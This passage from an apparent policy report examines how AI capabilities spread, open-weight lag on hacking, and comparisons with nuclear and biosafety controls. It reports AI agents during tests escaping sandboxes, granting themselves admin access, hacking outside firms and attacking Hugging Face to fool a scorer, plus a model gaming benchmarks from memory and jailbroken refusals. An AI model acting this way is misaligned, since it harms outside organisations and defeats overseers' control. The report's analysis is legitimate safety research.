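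A developer could also split the work to avoid reporting rules. A study that Ansari cites shows how the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory be disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. MIRI's draft treaty would monitor only jobs larger than 10²². Its inspectors would also register clusters of chips, which would make splitting harder to hide, but a developer could spread the jobs across cloud companies that do not share information, and each company would see only a modest customer.

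Spreading a training run across several sites makes it harder to find but does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and inefficient communication may increase that number. The chokepoint in chip making is therefore also a chokepoint for frontier training. A government that controls chip supplies can slow a rival's training without knowing where it takes place, but Khanna's inspectors or a saboteur would have to find the sites.

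### One copy and a million copies

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing one terabyte of weights alone would take 13 of them. Two standard servers with eight chips each would leave some memory for running the model. Together they use roughly 22 kilowatts, including cooling, about as much as a powerful electric-car charger. A single server with eight H200s, which are newer and have more memory, could just about hold the same model. MIRI's treaty would not require that server to be registered, because it has less computing power than 16 H100s.

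Suppose the 16 H100s produce 5,000 word fragments a second in total, and each agent needs 50. The two servers could then support 100 agents working around the clock. A government that wanted a million agents, closer to the workforce of geniuses that Amodei expects, would need 10,000 pairs of servers, or 160,000 chips. These would draw more than 200 megawatts, in the range of the largest data centres, which Sastry and colleagues say numbered only about 140 worldwide in 2023. Real output varies a great deal with a model's design, but the gap between 16 chips and 160,000 is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

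Withholding chips can therefore limit how many copies of a stolen or downloaded model a country runs, and so how much it gains from the model, but it cannot stop a small group from running a few copies. A hundred AI agents might be enough for a criminal gang, which could rent the servers or buy them second-hand. Chip making, frontier training and national-scale inference all have a chokepoint, though smuggling and licensed sales weaken it, whereas copying weights and running a few copies have none. A government that fears a rival state can learn something useful from uranium controls, but one that fears terrorists would have to stop dangerous weights from being stolen or released, or put its defences elsewhere.

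## How long a new capability stays in few hands

Theft, smuggling and open release all make it hard to keep an AI capability in few hands permanently. Supporters of restriction can reply that control doesn't need to be permanent. New capabilities usually appear first in models that a few companies train on the largest clusters, so everyone else has some time to prepare before other developers catch up. The strength of this reply depends on how long that period lasts and what people can get done in it.

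### Why new abilities start with the biggest spenders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* how a capability can spread quickly while the same few companies stay ahead. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute. Better chips raise it by doing more operations per dollar, and better algorithms by needing fewer operations for the same result. When they wrote, the performance per dollar of AI chips was doubling about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the operations needed for a given accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

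Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance, which helps the biggest spender too. For example, a leading company might reach some dangerous ability first, followed by a mid-sized company a few years later and eventually an individual. By then the leader would have abilities that neither of the others has.

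A leading developer's advantage grows if its budget grows. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 1 June 2026, capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out.

Pilz and colleagues infer that large investors will usually meet dangerous capabilities first, so overseeing those few companies can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. An important exception they mention is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A specialised biological tool might therefore never go through a stage when only rich companies could build it.

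In 2025, Toner distinguished two kinds of policy target. With a frontier target, a government tries to watch or slow the best current models, which it can do by watching the largest clusters. With a fixed-capability target, it tries to deny people a particular ability, such as engineering smallpox in a garage, and this gets harder each year as the ability gets cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that bomb-makers kept finding ways to use less uranium at lower enrichment. Inspectors would start with the enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

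Her alternative is to use the time before a capability spreads, the adaptation buffer, to prepare for the day when criminals have it.

### A formula for the lag

A short calculation gives a first estimate of how long the buffer should be. Suppose a leader with a training budget of L dollars is the first to reach some capability, and the cost of reaching it then falls by a factor of k every year. After t years the cost is L ÷ kᵗ. A follower with a smaller budget, F, can afford it once L ÷ kᵗ equals F, so the lag in years is

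t = ln(L ÷ F) ÷ ln(k)

The figures that Pilz and colleagues collected suggest that k is between 3 and 4. Multiplying their yearly rates for chips (1.4) and algorithms (2.5) gives about 3.6. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8 times a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price two years earlier, a fall of about 3.2 times a year. The last column below shows what would happen if costs fell much faster.

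| Leader's budget ÷ follower's budget | Lag if k = 3 | Lag if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years |

The lag grows slowly as the follower's budget shrinks, because each tenfold cut adds the same delay. Growth in that budget shortens the lag. If the budget triples each year while costs fall threefold, the follower's purchasing power grows ninefold a year, and a hundredfold gap closes in 2.1 years rather than 4.2. Even so, the formula suggests that defenders should have years to prepare for a capability that only a leading company can currently afford.

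### The measured lag

With frontier AI, defenders have had months before open-weight models matched closed ones. Researchers usually measure this lag by finding when a closed model first did as well as the best open-weight model. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on its general index, which combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it found an average lag of four months since January.

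*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports tests of models' hacking ability on 70 separate tasks, in skills such as reverse engineering, and in simulated corporate networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the separate tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in the network result because it has fewer networks than tasks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

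Lyptus Research ran 291 hacking tasks and found a lag of about 5.7 months, The Decoder reports. Evaluators disagreed about how far GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, trails the American frontier. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it about four months behind. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry found a longer gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

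| Who measured | When | What they tested | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, according to Kumari | September 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

None of these figures is precise. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, criticizes CAISI and Epoch AI for testing coding with simple standard tools rather than the ones developers train their models to use. AISI thinks its own set-up slightly understates what open models can do. *How far behind are open models?* notes that the first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky and would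 make the gap look longer than it is.

Tests of how well a model finds software flaws can overstate how it would do on unfamiliar software, because the model may remember the code. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it may distort the scores more than the gap between open and closed models.

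Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimate that a new capability stays in few hands for a few months at most. That is about right for general ability and slightly low for hacking.

### Why followers beat the formula

Epoch AI's data allow a rough check of the formula, using training operations as a stand-in for money. Anthropic used about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That May, DeepSeek released an updated R1 that took about 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations and scores almost the same on the general index. For this eightfold gap in compute, the formula predicts a lag of 11 months if costs fall tenfold a year and almost two years if they fall threefold, but the actual lag was three months.

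A second pair of models fits less well. xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 86 times as much compute as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4's score less than seven months later. For falling compute requirements alone to explain that, k, the factor by which they fall each year, would have to be about 3,000. Epoch AI calls its Grok estimate speculative. A month after Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher with about an eighth of the compute, according to another speculative Epoch AI estimate. Leaders don't always find the way to a capability that takes the least compute, and a follower can avoid their mistakes.

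Followers can also learn from the leader through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. This gives the follower worked examples that the leader had to pay to discover. If distillation cut a follower's cost tenfold, a hundredfold budget gap would have the same effect as a tenfold one, and the lag at k = 10 would fall from two years to one. Outsiders can't tell how much of the catching up is due to distillation.

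OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have training budgets of broadly similar size, so the formula implies that their capabilities should be close, and they usually are. Companies just behind them are also raising their spending.

Most of the people a government would worry about never train a model. They get a new capability when a richer developer publishes the weights of a model that has it, although the formula gives anyone with no training budget an infinite wait. The timing therefore depends on the budget of the best-funded company willing to publish, and barely on their own.

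Open-weight models take much less compute to train than the largest closed models. Epoch AI's estimates for eight of them, released between May 2025 and January 2026 by DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, all fall between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand H100 chips at full speed would do that much in about a week, not counting experiments and failed runs. Smugglers have brought many times that number of chips into China, so chip controls are unlikely to stop releases on this scale, though every one of these models would have broken the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft treaty. Far fewer companies can do the largest closed runs, which use 10 to 100 times the compute. Few companies can train either kind of model, so few people decide when the public gets a capability, even though nobody controls it afterwards.

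### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran something like a trial of the adaptation buffer in 2026. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how the company announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from sale. Only selected defenders could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic says it was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants.

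| Date in 2026 | What others could do |
|---|---|
| 23 April | OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated multi-step attacks |
| June | GLM-5.2, with public weights, reached the level of Claude models from November and February in UK AISI's tests |
| June | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks |
| 14 August | Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and gave selected security partners access |
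| About two weeks later | Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* shows that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on one test within 16 days. OpenAI must have been training GPT-5.5 long before Anthropic's announcement, so it was working in parallel rather than catching up. OpenAI sold access to the model, and one company's restraint cannot preserve the buffer if its competitors don't show the same restraint. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) is the source for the GPT-5.5-Cyber result and also reports the security firm Aisle's claim that its agents were beating Mythos in several tests. Aisle has a product to sell, but its claim fits the general picture that Anthropic's lead over other closed systems was short.

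Matching Mythos Preview with public weights took longer. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models of this kind "have now arrived". Their strongest evidence comes from ExploitBench, a test based on flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. For this ability, the lag was a little over four months between the two models' announcements, or nearly five months until GLM-5.3's weights were public.

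GLM-5.3 did less well on other tests. On an internal Anthropic benchmark, it gained full control of the target program in only 4 of 100 tasks, although Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 completed none. Irregular found that it could complete three of 13 realistic attack scenarios at least once, a level closed models began to reach with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Barry's estimate would place it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had therefore caught up at writing browser exploits, but probably not yet at hacking as a whole.

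The case weakens the view that withholding a model also withholds its abilities. The public could not use Mythos Preview, which must have made it hard to distil. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 may also have learned from models that anyone could pay to use. Either way, Anthropic's restriction kept Mythos Preview's skills from the public for less than six months.

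The restriction controlled who could use Mythos Preview in the meantime, but publishing a model's weights removes that control. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests, and within days several developers published versions with weakened refusals. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and has an interest in reporting these weaknesses. CAISI's separate assessment broadly agrees with Anthropic's findings about the model's abilities.

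### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The best-documented case is Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which fixed 423 security bugs in April, against roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits both better models and its own improved methods for steering them and filtering out false alarms. An organisation without engineers who could develop such methods would have got less from the same access.

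Even a few months before a capability spreads can be valuable. In one month with a restricted model, a capable team made more than a year's worth of repairs to Firefox.

A repair protects people only once they have installed it. Firefox is open source, and its developers publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can read the fix to find out what was broken. Writing a working exploit from that information used to take rare expertise. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches, the model produced eight working exploits. On 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it produced eight exploits that gave an attacker with an ordinary account full control.

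By October, a public model could do similar work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report in which GLM-5.3 turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic gave a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two flaws, and the model combined the flaws into an exploit. This took eight hours, $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention.

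A large wave of repairs therefore also gives attackers many clues. People who update promptly are safer than before Mythos Preview, while people who don't may be in more danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group of users updates half of its remaining unpatched machines each month, and another group updates half each year. After four months, 6 per cent of the first group's machines are still exposed, against 79 per cent of the second's. Waiting seven months instead of four would reduce the second group's share only to 67 per cent.

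### Which harms a few months can cover

Browsers, phones and large cloud services resemble the faster group, because their makers can find a flaw, fix it and send the update to users without asking anyone. Four to seven months is a useful head start for them. Hospitals, water companies and small public agencies are more like the slower group, since they may have to test an update against old equipment or replace equipment that its maker no longer supports. Toner's suggestions for cybersecurity include a large programme to train and support the operators of critical infrastructure, and plans for recovery across the economy after a major attack. Neither would be finished in seven months, although the recovery plans could at least be written.

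A few months would not be enough to prepare for an engineered pathogen if the work began only when a dangerous model appeared. Vaccine developers set a record with Covid-19, but still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisations in Western countries, and they knew which virus they were targeting. Nobody would know that before an attack, so Toner favours medicines that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment and better detection of outbreaks, all of which take years to put in place.

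Preparation can begin before the model exists, however. Toner's buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability. In 2025 she thought it had already started for helping novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving meaningful help. By that measure, governments have had more than a year of warning about this capability, far longer than open models lag behind closed ones.

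The lag in biology may also differ from the one in hacking. AISI says its results don't support inferences about other capabilities, and some useful biological models, such as AlphaFold, need little compute. Pilz and colleagues add that a better model may not help defenders much. Even a very capable protein predictor might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

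Competition between states is different because the leader keeps gaining new abilities. A rival four months behind gets each one four months late, when the leader already has others. Such a lead matters more in hacking and espionage, where software goes into use quickly, than in building ships or missiles, which takes years. Pilz and colleagues point out that a small lead can bring disproportionate rewards in direct contests, which is one reason governments value it.

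Toner doesn't propose the buffer as a solution to AI systems escaping human control. She argues that societies have experience with dangerous tools reaching criminals but not with machines more capable than people. A company could also lose control of its own model during the buffer, before anybody else had a copy.

### Whether the buffer is shrinking

The lag, measured in months, has shown no clear trend in 2026. UK AISI found that it had narrowed over the previous two years, to between four and eight months by December 2025. Epoch AI's general estimate then rose slightly, from three months to four. Interconnects reports that the gap on the same index has stayed between about three and seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. For hacking, AISI saw the lag clearly narrow between 2025 and mid-2026, but estimates for GLM-5.3 range from four to seven months. Estimates from different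 methods differ by more than the lag has changed.

The time defenders can use is probably getting shorter, because attackers now need less time and money once they have a model. On 25 June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that users of Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Running a capable model is also getting cheaper, though at very uneven rates. AISI compared prices for pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. The price of an equivalent result fell by a factor of about 2.5 in four months in the first comparison, and about 45 in five months in the second. These are advertised prices, which may not match what the companies spend.

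Hardware is becoming less of an obstacle too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A column in Lawfare concludes that governments should prepare for a world in which anybody can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". That may be right about the next few years, but it is a poor argument against delay, since every extra month before then lets more of the slow organisations update their systems.

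Companies that publish weights could themselves extend the time a new capability stays in few hands. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, while Z.ai's limits on access were temporary. Z.ai's two weeks of testing added about a tenth to the four months since Anthropic's announcement. Z.ai would lose customers if it held models back for longer, and the delay would achieve little if Moonshot AI or DeepSeek published a similar model first. Developers could also give software makers more time to prepare, without delaying a release, by telling them during training what the next model is likely to do.

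## Whether one site can cause a catastrophe without wide adoption

Giving defenders a head start does not protect against the company that has the new capability first. Developers run their strongest models for weeks or months before outsiders can use them. People who compare AI to reactors and high-containment laboratories fear that a catastrophe could begin inside one organisation during that time. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe without wide adoption depends on what would have to happen for a model to harm many people.

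### From the site to the victims

Once a nuclear weapon explodes, it kills without anyone doing anything more. Blast and heat reach people within seconds, and survivors can only shelter from the fallout. A damaged reactor harms people more slowly. After Chernobyl, wind carried radioactive iodine onto pasture, cows ate the grass and children drank the milk. Soviet officials were slow to stop children from drinking it, and thousands later developed thyroid cancer. Poland gave about ten million children ordinary iodine, which keeps the thyroid from absorbing the radioactive kind.

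An escaped pathogen needs people to carry it. In 2004 the SARS virus infected workers at a Beijing laboratory. Nine people fell ill and one died before quarantine ended the outbreak. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s came back and spread around the world, and many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Influenza is much harder to stop than SARS because people pass it on before they feel ill, whereas SARS patients were most infectious once visibly sick.

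An AI model in a data centre produces only data. To hurt anyone, it has to act on a computer that someone else runs, influence a person, or supply a design that someone makes in a laboratory.

| Hazard | What has to happen outside the site | Who could still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | Nothing, once it explodes | Almost nobody |
| Reactor accident | Wind and water carry material to people and food | Officials who evacuate people, ban food and hand out iodine |
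| Escaped pathogen | People infect one another | Doctors, contact tracers and vaccine makers |
| AI misuse by a small group | The group breaks into systems, or gets materials and does laboratory work | System owners, laboratory suppliers, police |
| A developer's own use of a model | Computers or people carry out what the model produces | The developer's staff, and outsiders if they know |
| Autonomous action during development | An agent finds a way into other people's systems | The developer, its contractors, owners of the systems |

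The owners of those systems don't need to have adopted AI, because an attack through networks depends on the adoption of computers, which happened long ago. A hospital that has never bought an AI product is still online. In 2017 hackers hid destructive code, known as NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. The code crossed borders within hours and did an estimated $10 billion of damage, though it killed few people, if any. A small team can therefore do enormous economic harm with a tool that nobody else has.

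### Misuse by a small group

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accept that attackers need not wait for slow adoption, but they expect a lack of practical skill to hold back would-be bioterrorists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on that point. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the companies' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without instruction for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus not known to cause disease, and the staff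 who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62.

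So few people finished that little can be concluded from the main result alone. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and with the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their statistical model estimated a 1.3-fold increase for the core tasks, which would raise the internet group's 6.6 per cent to about 9 per cent, or about 16 per cent at the top of the plausible range. The AI models clearly did not give novices the skills of virologists. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often recommended incorrect sequences and reagents.

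The trial also left out the steps that outsiders can most easily block, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials. A real group would need to persuade suppliers to sell to it and find somewhere to work. It would also have to join the tasks into one project, which the participants never had to do. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet when it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993 it infected nobody, partly because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain.

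This evidence is reassuring about novices working alone in 2025, but much less so about later models or trained biologists, who can judge when a model is wrong. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and no research group appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

Cyberattacks require no laboratory work. In October 2026 India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said criminals were using free AI tools to break into Indian systems for money, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). Attacks that used to take days from first entry to final damage now took a few hours. System owners can still stop such attacks, but they have much less time.

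### A developer's own use of its models

One fear about internal use is that a company's leaders could use an unreleased model to gain power over rivals or governments. No such case is publicly known. Cloud suppliers, courts or governments could step in if they found out. The leaders would also need employees to go along with it, but that protection weakens as AI takes over more of the work and fewer employees have to agree.

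The other fear is that the model itself does harm through the access it has inside the company. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the closest evidence, although it happened during tests, not everyday use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

The agents also broke into OpenAI. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security-monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate test, another unreleased model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. An intrusion could therefore continue after the test in which it began.

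At that stage, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have intervened, and its staff missed several chances. A team saw agents using an unauthorised message board in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. After agents overloaded an internal service in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had carried out the attack.

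### What the agents reached and what harm they did

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords and some internal data, Axios reports. They also reached five customer datasets, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), but Hugging Face found that no unauthorised software change had reached its users. Other organisations download models and software from Hugging Face, so a tampered file there could have spread much as NotPetya did.

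OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Across six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials taken from a security company to go further into that company's systems. A third, unreleased model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real.

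*Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into an outside service. According to press reports summarised in Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*, the model altered the victim's internal environment. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and stopped when it recognised that they were real. Google says Gemini did no harm there.

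Other cases have since come out:

- CERT-In said that models under test had read Indian organisations' confidential records, and that the AI companies had volunteered this.
- Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, adds agents that got into Australia's Medicare statistics service and a research organisation's private data.
- Researchers in Britain recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents during tests that involved real outside systems, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*.

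Few victims noticed the intrusions. None of the Indian organisations did, and neither did the first two that Anthropic managed to contact. In 1986 a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted to the accident. Fallout sets off instruments wherever it lands, but an intruding AI agent leaves traces mainly in the victim's records, so a developer that stayed silent might never be found out.

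Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would include about 43. The rate is also a poor guide when agents influence one another. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, identified about 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Reactor engineers have a similar problem with backup systems. Two generators are a strong safeguard if they fail independently, but at Fukushima in 2011 a single tsunami disabled almost all of the plant's backup generators.

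### Two readings of the incidents

Daalder takes the break-ins as proof that the danger has already arrived, because AI attacked companies "that never consented to be part of the experiment". OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and says that agents can now take dangerous actions that nobody directed. On this reading, one AI site can cause a catastrophe without wide adoption, as a reactor or laboratory can. The main model was not on sale, and its victims were vulnerable because they ran computers connected to the internet.

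On the other reading, these were ordinary security failures that did limited damage. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. It had told Claude that the test was a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with its contractor, Irregular. Claude got in through weak passwords and other basic flaws. Google also denies that Gemini was misaligned, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* Even at Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reports, an employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Security experts quoted in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) said companies need better access controls.

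The second reading fits most of the cases well. Irregular's faulty set-up was behind the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and reportedly another at OpenAI, so breaches at four companies are weaker evidence of a general problem than they seem. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they did not establish an industry pattern but did mean the risk was "no longer hypothetical".

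The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain this way, because nobody had left the internet connection open. The agents used previously unknown flaws to get out of their isolated environment, then shared what they had learned. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's normal settings can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. That is encouraging for customers, but companies often switch safeguards off during testing to find out what a model can do, so protection is weakest before release, which is the period that concerns people worried about a single site.

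The limited damage is also less comforting than it looks. According to METR and Redwood, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They took control of live servers despite Hugging Face's defences. The harm was limited largely because the agents had no use for destruction, but a criminal directing similar agents might.

Even so, getting into a company's servers is a long way from killing large numbers of people. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. Engineers could respond to an AI attack on a power grid in the same way, unless it damaged equipment that takes months to replace. The incidents therefore show that one company's unreleased model can affect people outside the company, but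 not yet that it could cause a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear bomb or a pandemic.

Outside defences sometimes worked. The registry where Mythos 5 published its malicious software automatically removed the package after about an hour, which limited the number of affected systems to 15. One of them was a scanner that the security company used to check software for malware.

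## Whether biosafety levels fit dangers discovered after training

The Claude and OpenAI models that broke into other companies' systems did so while developers were still finding out what the models could do. Microbiologists usually know which organism is in a vial and choose the room, clothing and cabinet before anyone opens it. AI developers who borrowed the idea of graded precautions have had to apply it to models whose abilities nobody knows until after training.

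### How a laboratory chooses its precautions

American laboratories take their biosafety levels from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, an advisory manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have issued in successive editions since 1984. Its editors call "protocol-driven risk assessment" the core principle because no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. A laboratory therefore can't choose a level just by looking up the organism.

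*Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the previous edition, divides the judgement into five steps. Stony Brook University gives its researchers much the same steps from the current edition.

1. Staff identify the dangers of the organism: how readily it infects people, how ill it makes them, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists.
2. They identify the dangers of the procedure, such as needles or equipment that throws fine droplets into the air.
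3. They choose a biosafety level and any extra precautions.
4. They check the skills of the people and the condition of the equipment.
5. A biosafety professional, an expert on the organism and the institution's biosafety committee review the result.

For the first step, scientists can consult risk groups, which rank organisms from 1 to 4. Group 1 organisms don't make healthy adults ill. Group 4 organisms cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually can't prevent or treat. The biosafety level, which describes the precautions, doesn't always match the organism's risk group. Scientists who expose animals to an infectious mist, for example, need more protection than colleagues doing routine work with the same organism.

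Most of the knowledge behind these choices comes from earlier accidents and infections. The manual summarizes the routes of infection and past laboratory cases for particular organisms. *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, infected many laboratory workers, and researchers estimated that inhaling about ten particles is enough to cause infection.

The manual also covers unidentified organisms. A hospital laboratory that receives a patient's sample doesn't know what is in it, so the CDC and NIH recommend treating it as BSL-2 work unless something points to a more dangerous agent. A scientist who thinks a strain is weaker than its parent needs experimental data before relaxing the precautions. Excessive caution can also cause problems, since staff may start to bypass rules they find needlessly burdensome.

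### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and said it had loosely modelled the policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but added little to what a search engine offered. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

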